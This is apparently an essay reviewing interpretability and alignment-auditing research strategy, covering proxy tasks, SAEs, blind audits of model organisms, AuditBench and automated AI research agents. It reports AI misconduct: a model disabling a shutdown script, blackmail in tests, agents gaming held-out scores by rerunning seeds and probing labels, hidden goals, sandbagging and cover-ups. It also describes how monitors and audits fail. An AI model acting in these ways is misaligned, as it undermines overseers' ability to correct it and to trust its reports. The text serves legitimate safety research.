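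Goodhart's law applies to proxy tasks too. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team therefore tells researchers to keep looking for ways a method could do well on the task without advancing the goal, and to change the task when that happens.

It also tells them to try simple methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's chain of thought. Its main example is a study of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal. The model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The chain of thought suggested that the model was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow, although its behavior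 had looked like self-preservation. When the researchers wrote in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They stopped there, without examining the model's internals.

### Curiosity and deadlines

For projects that start from curiosity, without a proxy task, Google DeepMind recommends that researchers work in a realistic setting, explore for a fixed time, and then find an objective test of what they found. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising. Researchers who reach the deadline without a test can set only one more fixed period.

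The test should measure the model's behaviour. Suppose a researcher thinks a latent represents awareness of being tested. Showing that the latent affects the model and seems correctly labelled is weaker evidence than showing that a vector made from test-related prompts changes how often the model blackmails someone.

Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using SAEs to study why models make up facts. They found latents that seemed to track whether the model knew anything about the person or thing it was asked about. Steering with these latents could make the model refuse to answer a simple question, or invent an answer when it would otherwise have said "I don't know".

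One commenter on the strategy objected that the most important breakthroughs rarely have a theory of impact in advance. DeepMind's rules partly meet this objection, because researchers only have to show an exploratory project's use afterwards, though they have to do so soon.

Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. One project Lindsey supervised, led by Christina Lu, began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" is, meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal, then noticed that the direction along which activations varied most seemed to represent that character. This led to objective questions, such as whether keeping activations high along that direction would make a model harder to jailbreak without making it less capable.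 A two-week limit with a single two-week extension might have ended the project before it reached those questions.

Lindsey also has a good reason for keeping some measurements out of the search. The researchers began the Sonnet 4.5 work by asking what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. If they had searched for vectors that increased blackmail, finding more of it would have shown very little. They could safely optimise a vector to suppress test awareness, but had to keep the rate of misbehaviour out of the search and measure it only at the end.

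DeepMind replies that Lindsey's team can work with looser rules because it is among the first to study each new Claude model, has private training data, and is unusually good at choosing what to pursue. Stricter rules are sensible for researchers who lack those advantages, but both sides are arguing from projects that worked. A fair comparison would include projects that a deadline ended too early and projects that went on for months without results.

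### Model organisms or present-day problems

Another commenter preferred to use model organisms, whose flaws are known, as proxies instead of present-day problems. DeepMind's team lists finding a model organism's hidden goal as a good proxy task, but doesn't recommend model organisms for open-ended exploration. They are artificial and unlike the most advanced models, so researchers could easily end up studying a quirk of how someone created the flaw.

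The shutdown study shows the trouble with using present-day problems to test alignment tools. Gemini's behaviour looked misaligned but turned out to have a harmless cause, so it would have been a poor test of a tool for finding hidden motives, because even a tool that never finds any would have passed. Researchers who study deception have the same difficulty, since they must first find natural examples and establish that the model was being deceptive. DeepMind accepts that it would be reasonable to postpone work on lie detection until there are better examples.

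The commenter has the stronger case on the narrow question of whether a tool can find a hidden flaw at all. But success on a model organism does not show whether the tool would find a flaw that arose on its own.

### Rival explanations for a good result

Joshi and colleagues accept that results on well-chosen tasks are a better guide than reconstruction or interpretability scores. But they argue that success on a proxy task shows little unless it rules out other explanations under which a method would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal.

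Suppose that a detector gets a perfect score on a set of lies, and that every lie in the set came from a request to play a character. The detector may recognise lying (L) or only role play (R). By Bayes' rule,

P(L | score) / P(R | score) = [P(L) / P(R)] × [P(score | L) / P(score | R)]

Both explanations predict a perfect score, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Testing the detector on lies told without role play would change the odds, because the two explanations predict different scores on that test.

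Joshi and colleagues interpret the failure of SAE probes on unfamiliar data in the same way. They think the training data didn't determine which latents should matter elsewhere, so probes that relied on the wrong ones could do equally well in training. They see this as a reason to constrain and evaluate SAEs better rather than discard them. They accept that for exploration it may be enough that a method works, but argue that for safety-critical uses people need to know why it works and when it will stop working.

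One result from the Sonnet 4.5 work supports them. According to Google DeepMind, several steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, yet didn't lead it to blackmail anyone. A researcher who used the absence of such remarks as a proxy would have rated these vectors as complete successes. The shutdown study also doesn't rule out a rival explanation. A confused model would comply once the prompt was clear, but so might a model that preferred to keep running but obeyed firm orders.

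DeepMind already tells researchers to look for ways a proxy could mislead them, so part of the disagreement is about how formally to do this. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state exactly what quantity they are estimating, what interventions they can make and which explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence. They admit that the strongest evidence, about what a model would have done on the same prompt with different activations, is exceptionally difficult to get. They also think the standard should depend on how the result will be used, because separating two classes requires less knowledge of a model's structure than editing one fact does.

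Their point about evidence is correct, and researchers can act on much of it without the formal theory. They can name the most plausible rival explanation and run a test where the two explanations predict different results. In the shutdown study, they could remove the conflict between the instructions without giving the model a firmer order to shut down.

### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on SAEs for GPT-4, defended the older ambition in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares current methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment adds a little information, and the combined results may be misleading. A debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the program as it runs, can show at once that many assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks a similar understanding of models would help most when behaviour isn't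 enough evidence, for example when a model may only be pretending to be aligned.

Gao also expects future AI to be very different from today's. If people don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. A method they understand is more likely to keep working, or at least to fail with some warning.

DeepMind worries that long-term research without clear milestones loses direction. Gao replies that progress towards complete understanding is measurable. One test replaces a feature's real activations with those that a written explanation predicts, then measures how much worse the model performs. Another checks whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use less strict ones. Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour, because a result that passes a stricter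 test may look no more impressive than an older one, which discourages people from attempting stricter tests.

Gao cites smaller circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers traced how a small language model selects which of two names should complete a sentence. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500 channels, and it left out the MLP neurons. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the group does this in models it trained from scratch to be easier to interpret, and randomly chosen neurons in those models are much harder to understand than those in the circuits. Gao guesses that the method can be extended to existing models, and hopes for a fully interpretable GPT-1, the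 small model OpenAI released in 2018.

One commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable because models absorb more of the world's detail than any person could hold. The commenter argued that even a perfect answer to a single question would require proof that nothing elsewhere in the model changes it. Imperfect answers are also hard to get, since other parts of a network often compensate when researchers disable one. The commenter saw no reason to call the work ambitious if it aims only for more reliable answers, but still wanted most of these projects to continue, partly because they seem more likely to apply to very different future systems.

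Google DeepMind takes a similar view. It can't rule out that reverse-engineering will succeed and calls it one bet among several. But it sees no sign that models built to be interpretable will become cheap enough to compete with the most advanced models, and it wants ambitious work judged by what people can do with it.

Another reader proposed returning to one-layer models and fully understanding them before moving on to larger ones. Anthropic's experience with handwritten-digit networks is discouraging for this plan. The networks had only 16 to 64 neurons per layer, but the researchers found them harder to explain than expected and moved on to language models before they had succeeded.

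Much of the disagreement is about time. Another commenter argued that simpler methods will stop being useful once developers train against what they detect, because models will learn to hide it. Complete understanding might let developers correct the cause instead, and might be harder to evade. This commenter considers an approach promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives particular weight to the next two to five. If AI agents can do much of the research, as they did in Goodfire's experiments on neurons, ten years of human effort could take far less time, which makes complete understanding a more attractive goal than it was in 2025.

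### Anthropic's new priorities

Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's team had moved in the same direction. The team had mainly followed a long-term plan to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. Over the past year it had shifted much of its effort to research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

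Lindsey gives several reasons:

- Reading what models write may catch fewer problems in future. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators need to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation affected its decisions.
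- Alignment training often generalises poorly. Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts, so Anthropic wants to predict better what its training will do.

The team still does basic research on generalisation and on how models think, including new work that describes a model's thinking at different levels of detail.

These reasons are about new needs. Poor generalisation is a disappointing result, but for alignment training, not for interpretability tools. DeepMind's March 2025 decision was based mainly on SAEs failing tests. Its December strategy had both kinds of reason, because the team was disappointed by the progress of reverse-engineering and also had more capable models to study, which showed behaviour such as test awareness that earlier models hardly showed.

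Poor results and new needs support different conclusions. If SAEs do worse than linear probes at a task, that is a reason not to use SAEs for that task, however urgent it is. A new need can make the long-term plan a lower priority without making it less likely to succeed.

The need for monitoring also doesn't show that the available tools can provide it. Lindsey writes that the decline of written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. But deception probes have missed whole categories of lies, and natural language autoencoders produce descriptions with made-up details. Google DeepMind's researchers no longer believe, as they once did, that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. If Anthropic relied on activation monitors before evaluating them on the misbehaviour it most wants to catch, it would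 be adopting another method before measuring whether the method achieves its purpose.

### Learning or convergence

The agreement between DeepMind and Anthropic is weaker evidence than two independent decisions would be, because their researchers influence one another, though such influence can spread good evidence as easily as fashion. DeepMind's leading example of its new approach came from Lindsey's team, and Lindsey helped DeepMind compare the two teams' methods. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, who had worked together on the study of 113 datasets, ended up on different sides. Engels helped write DeepMind's strategy, and Kantamneni was a main author of Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders.

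DeepMind's change looks like learning, since it followed tests that could have gone the other way. Anthropic has also changed one practice. In 2024, its researchers compared SAEs with only weak versions of rival methods, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later presented natural language autoencoders together with a comparison against other tools in an audit. The broader shift in Anthropic's priorities looks more like a response to circumstances, and it could be right even if none of the team's earlier beliefs about reverse-engineering were wrong.

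The field as a whole had not abandoned the older aim. An online survey of AI safety research lists an estimated 100–200 full-time equivalents under *Reverse engineering* and 30–60 under *Other interpretability*, which includes pragmatic work. These figures are rough, the groups overlap, and the estimates may predate Anthropic's announcement. Work on SAEs also continued. In June 2026, researchers in Anthropic's Fellows Program published a new variant that averages over whole conversation turns.

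One reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* was glad that OpenAI and DeepMind were taking complementary approaches, and hoped that researchers would keep diversifying. Gao replied that the post was a personal opinion, not necessarily the view of OpenAI's team. Kitcher's model of divided effort gives a reason to share the reader's hope, but it relies on competition to spread researchers across approaches. Competition may not do this when AI companies all need to monitor their newest models and explain what went wrong with them. If every company puts those needs first, slow research aimed at fully understanding models will depend more on outside researchers, who can't study the inside of the most advanced models.

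## Ways to decide when to commit to a method

Before committing to a method, a research group can test it, adopt it provisionally or wait for a better test. The choice depends largely on how often a bad method would pass the test. Researchers have begun to measure how well their tools work by planting flaws in models and seeing who finds them. Experiments also support not using the final test while searching for a method. The case for stopping rules and preregistration still rests mostly on argument.

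### What a test is worth

In this example with invented numbers, a group thinks there is a 40% chance that a new method has its target property. Adopting the method is worth 100 if it has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and the existing alternative is worth 35. Committing to the new method now has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 = 40, so it is slightly better than the alternative.

Suppose the group can first run a test that 90% of good methods and 20% of bad ones pass. The new method then passes with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. After a pass, the chance that it is good is 0.36/0.48 = 75%, so adopting it is worth 75. After a failure, the chance is only about 8%, and the group chooses the alternative. The expected value is

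0.48 × 75 + 0.52 × 35 = 54.2

The test is therefore worth running if the resources it uses are worth less than 14.2. A perfect test would raise the expected value by 21, to 61, so no test of this method can be worth more than 21.

Now suppose that 85% of bad methods pass. The new method has an 87% chance of passing, and a pass raises the chance that it is good from 40% to only 41%. The expected value is about 40.6, barely more than the group gets by committing immediately.

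Researchers know that null baselines are bad, so the share of them that pass gives a rough estimate of how often bad methods pass. The estimate is probably low, since a carefully designed method that doesn't work should pass more often than one with random parts. A metric that null baselines also pass is barely worth collecting, even if it takes little effort. In this example, the metric would be worthless if more than about 88% of bad methods passed, because the group would then adopt the new method even if it failed.

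The group's initial confidence matters too. If it started out 90% sure of the method, even the better test would not change its decision, because the method would still have a 53% chance of working after failing the test. An overconfident group therefore sees no reason to test, like the doctors who thought it unethical to give heart patients a placebo.

### Delay, switching costs and missing tests

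Testing takes time, and the options may lose value in the meantime. If waiting reduced the value of every option by the same percentage, the better test would be worth waiting for as long as the loss was below 26%, and the weaker test as long as it was below 1.4%.

The group could avoid the delay by adopting the method at once and testing it while using it, but it would lose some value if the test failed and it had to switch. If switching reduces the value by 10, the expected value is 54.2 − 0.52 × 10 = 49, which is better than waiting if waiting loses more than about 10%. If switching reduces the value by more than about 27, a failed test no longer changes the decision, because the alternative is then worth less than an 8% chance of success with the current method. Lock-in can therefore make a test pointless, which is a reason to run the test before building much on the method.

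If no good test exists, the group can gamble on the new method, choose the alternative, wait for a test or build one. Waiting makes sense if a good test is likely to arrive before the options lose much of their value. For this decision alone, the group could justify spending up to 14.2 to build a test as good as the better one above, and more if other groups could use it to judge other methods.

Nobody knows the value of a research method or the chance that it works, so these calculations are better for comparing tests than for making the final decision. Researchers can measure how often a test gives the wrong answer if they have some cases where they know the right one.

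### Blind audits

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind audit in which separate teams searched a model organism for its hidden flaw, the goal of doing whatever reward models would rate highly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found it.

Searching the training data was probably one of the most useful tools, as in the audit that tested natural language autoencoders. Marks (2025) notes in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that an auditor who finds one of the documents about the model's goal immediately understands most of the picture. The safety researcher Fabien Roger commented that such searches obviously helped a great deal. In another 2025 audit, of models that deliberately underperformed on tests, auditors couldn't identify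 those models with access only to their inputs and outputs.

Human audits are hard to repeat, because auditors who know the answer can't take part again. Auditors also vary in skill, so four teams are too few to show which tool made the difference. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* tries to solve this by giving the same task to AI agents. A single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time, and a system that ran many agents and combined their findings did so 42% of the time. Interpretability and training-data search were the most important tools. However, the researchers developed the agents on the same model they tested them on, which may have inflated the results.

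They also had only one model of this kind. Marks estimates that building it took 8 to 12 months of staff time, although a similar one would now take 1.5 to 3 months.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 flawed models so that their results wouldn't depend on just one. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each behaviour. They trained two on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. In each pair, they trained one model more strongly than the other not to confess.

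An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. These are some of the average success rates:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Automated prompts to continue a text | 58.0% |
| Automated prompts to write the user's message | 53.2% |
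| Automated prompts that begin the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best set-ups, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, though they did help with some behaviours. In one type of model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAEs and 15 with automated prompts to continue a text.

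How much the tools helped depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, tools for inspecting the model's internals raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, 9 of the 12 tools made the agent less successful than it was with chat alone, and none raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

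Anthropic's earlier study found interpretability tools among the most helpful. The two studies used different agents and tools, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the AuditBench results show that judging a tool on a single model organism is risky.

A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the agent. Some of the models cheat on impossible programming tasks by hardcoding the answers the tests expect. SAE latents for one such model pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Anyone grading only the SAE's output would have overrated it. But a more capable agent or a human expert might have used the same evidence well, so a low score doesn't show that a tool is useless.

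Since all 56 models have a planted flaw, the success rates also don't show how often a tool would lead an auditor to flag a harmless model as flawed. Anthropic included harmless models in a blind test of a lighter version of its pre-release audit. A human auditor working with an AI agent had to distinguish three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work from two ordinary ones.

### Should auditing have a score?

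In August 2025, before AuditBench existed, Marks proposed that researchers measure progress in alignment auditing by how often AI agents succeed on a standard set of flawed models. Unlike people who design model architectures or make software run faster, alignment researchers mostly don't agree on which numbers they want to improve. Marks thinks this leaves newcomers unsure what to work on, makes it hard to see which approaches deserve more investment, and gives a few influential people too much say over what counts as progress. With a shared score, someone who invents a way of comparing two models could check whether it helps an agent discover that one of them has become broadly misaligned.

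Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" because they mislead people. Ngo argued that the more important a scientific advance is, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve. It would have been about as hard to predict which puzzles in biology Darwin's theory would explain as to invent the theory. Ngo wanted junior researchers to concentrate on understanding misalignment rather than on optimising a proxy someone else had designed.

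Marks agreed that a bad metric is worse than none, but thought Ngo should say what was wrong with this one. Marks also argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real.

Ngo's warning fits what happened with SAEs, where reconstruction error improved for more than a year without a clear gain in usefulness. But finding a known flaw is much closer to the purpose of an audit than reconstructing activations is. Doubts about the flawed models are a stronger objection to the proposal. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, worried that these models are too unlike the cases that matter most. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so questioning them works better than it would on a more capable model that was hiding something. AuditBench gives this worry some support, because the prompting tools that did best overall lost most of their advantage on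 the models hardest to audit.

Roger thought most of the value lies in building better flawed models, and expected each tool to work almost always on some models and almost never on others. Marks accepted that building the models is the hard part. He also wanted tests on flaws that arose by accident, such as the sycophancy in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew.

### Checking the instrument

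Sometimes the measurement itself is faulty. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six such faults from a research programme on how models decide to refuse requests. Each produced a plausible number that at first looked like a finding.

One test measured how much of a direction lies within a group of directions that represent moral concepts. At the point where the model OLMo-3 decides whether to refuse, directions already known to be moral scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the threshold of 0.557 that random directions would rarely reach. A low score at that point therefore couldn't show that a direction was unrelated to morality.

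Another measurement divided an effect among the parts of the model. The shares should have added up to 1 but added up to 3.05. The measurement still passed its check, which rejected only totals below 0.90. Correcting for how this model rescales its activations brought the total to 0.9999.

Reblitz-Richardson recommends four checks:

- Try the measurement first on something where the answer is known.
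- If an intervention gives chaotic results, see whether it has a sensible effect on another outcome that it should change.
- Calculate how much data the experiment needs before running it.
- Report the layer at which the measurement took place, and whether the model had already made its decision by then.

The last check removed an apparent difference in how Llama and OLMo decide. The difference fell from 1.03 to 0.26 when measured at an earlier layer, before Llama had decided. The sample-size calculation stopped a larger repeat of another experiment, because no feasible amount of data could have settled the question.

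There is some evidence that the checks work, because they changed several conclusions. But all of it comes from one research programme, which established each fault on only one or two of its four models. The evidence also doesn't show how often the checks would reject a sound measurement.

Using several metrics offers little protection if they share a fault. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the scores that researchers use to choose between circuits. To score a circuit, researchers replace the signals from the rest of the model, for example with signals from another prompt, and measure how closely the output matches the full model's. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits and checked which one better reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts. On four language-model tasks, the main score ranked the worse circuit higher in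 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the automatic method used to find the circuits.

In these tasks, the worse circuit did better on all three scores in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%). Agreement among the scores is weak evidence that a circuit is better, because they come from the same runs with the same replaced signals. The researchers selected 100 cases in which the worse circuit had done better on the main score, and restored some of the model's original signals. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, which supports their view that the replacements partly caused the errors, although they could try up to 50 restorations per case.

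Most of the errors were small. Only 144 of the 1,354 shared errors lowered how well the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour by five percentage points or more. The final check on new prompts also used replaced signals, so the circuit that counts as better might work better only when signals are replaced.

### AI researchers and held-out tests

A test becomes less informative when people or AI agents optimise against it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with labels from a much weaker one. The agents tried to raise the *performance gap recovered*,

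PGR = (A − A_weak) / (A_best − A_weak)

where A is the accuracy of the strong model after this training, A_weak is the weak model's accuracy and A_best is what the strong model achieves with correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days on existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on other tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. When the researchers applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's own training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They had tried only one simple way of drawing out Sonnet's own judgements, and they suspect it didn't work well enough.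 Still, a high score on the original task did not predict a gain in a production model.

The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they used the test scores to guide their search. One agent tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Agents also changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct labels. Wen and colleagues had not predicted these tricks. They found that limiting submissions prevented them only when the limit was very strict, such as ten over hundreds of hours.

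Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, took more precautions. Their agents looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Each kind had three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. The researchers then chose among the leading methods using a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw, and tested the chosen ones with Petri, which had played no part in the choice.

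The top-scoring method for each of the ten behaviours beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. These methods also did better in almost all the Petri audits and still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

These experiments are good evidence for keeping the final test out of the search. In the first, outside tests showed that a gain didn't carry over to a production model. In the second, they confirmed that the gains held on new tests. The later study also tried a production model, by having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% for alignment on Petri, compared with 72% for the released version. But Sonnet had been optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

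### Stopping rules, preregistration and portfolios

A stopping rule states beforehand what result would make a group drop a method. In the worked example, the group should drop the method if the chance that it works falls below 35%. The argument for writing this down is that people may excuse a bad result once they have invested in a method. Google DeepMind's deadlines for exploratory projects are one such rule, but the case for them is based on projects that went well.

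While developing their system of AI researchers, Wen and colleagues found that the agents did worse when they had to follow fixed steps from an idea to a full training run. When free to choose, the agents first ran quick, small experiments to check whether an idea's main assumption held. This is a little evidence for early tests, but it also suggests that rigid rules can do harm. For example, if a method scores badly because its training became unstable, a team following a rule based only on the score would drop it, while a researcher who read the training logs might be able to fix it. Wen and colleagues didn't confirm these lessons at full scale.

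*Preregistration* means fixing a plan before seeing the results. Chen and colleagues made each agent describe its method in a short paper before training, and the agent couldn't change the text afterwards. This stops an agent from inventing a new justification for a lucky result, but the agent can still try repeatedly to get one. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of the 39 the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a better score.

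Reblitz-Richardson published dated amendments to the research plan, so readers can see that one of the main conclusions was replaced twice as later data came in. Reblitz-Richardson had also correctly predicted in the plan that one comparison would remain unresolved at the sample size used. Preregistration is practical in this field and makes changes of mind visible. But neither project compared its decisions with those of a similar project without preregistration, so the claim that preregistration helps researchers choose better methods is still supported only by argument.

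The direct evidence about portfolios of methods conflicts. Wen and colleagues gave each of nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting direction. This team improved faster and reached a higher score than nine agents without such directions, which soon settled on similar ideas. Chen and colleagues, however, found no correlation between the variety of their agents' ideas and the agents' performance. Giving five agents different ideas that came from human researchers didn't help either. In both experiments the agents could find out within hours whether an idea worked, so neither tests Kitcher's argument for dividing a field, which matters most when finding out takes years.

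The case for using a variety of auditing tools is stronger. In 41 of 64 AuditBench runs, agents with Petri's summaries identified models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, up from 17 with chat alone. But they identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60 with chat alone. Agents with the summaries could still chat with the models, but they did so much less and relied too heavily on the summaries. Several audits with different tools may therefore find more than a single audit with every tool.

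### Choosing research directions

Someone still has to decide which methods to test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider this a task without clear criteria for success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The task includes deciding whether a direction is worth pursuing and whether the field's research is broad enough. They note that 19th-century physicists widely believed in the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, despite a lack of evidence. Later experiments and theory corrected the mistake. In alignment, a mistake could lead a company to release a dangerous AI before anyone notices the error.

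Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that handing this research to AI agents could make the problem worse, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work. Training on human approval tends to leave in place the errors that people don't notice. If agents also design the metrics, a flaw in one metric will affect all the later research that optimises it. Agents that share the same weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, so ten studies may provide much less evidence than they seem to.

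The possibility that several studies share a false assumption can greatly weaken their evidence that a model is safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous because it is secretly pursuing its own goal. A safe model passes every study, and a dangerous one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the model passes ten independent studies, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.01%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that all ten studies share a false assumption that would let a dangerous model pass every time. The chance that the model is dangerous after passing all ten is then about 1.1%, roughly a hundred times higher.

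Anthropic is more optimistic and suggests that agents might make up for poor judgement by running very many cheap experiments. This worked for training a strong model with weak labels, but Anthropic had deliberately chosen a problem with one objective score. Agents can't solve a problem this way if nobody can measure it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare kinds of misbehaviour may have no benchmark.

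Bowkis and colleagues support their case with examples of AI errors, such as false proofs and exaggerated results, but have no experiment on choosing research directions. They propose giving agents the notes and code from a project that finished after the agents' training data ended, and comparing how well agents and people continue it. The history of SAEs would suit such a test. An agent with no data from after mid-2024 would have to decide whether to keep working on them without knowing how they would later compare with linear probes.
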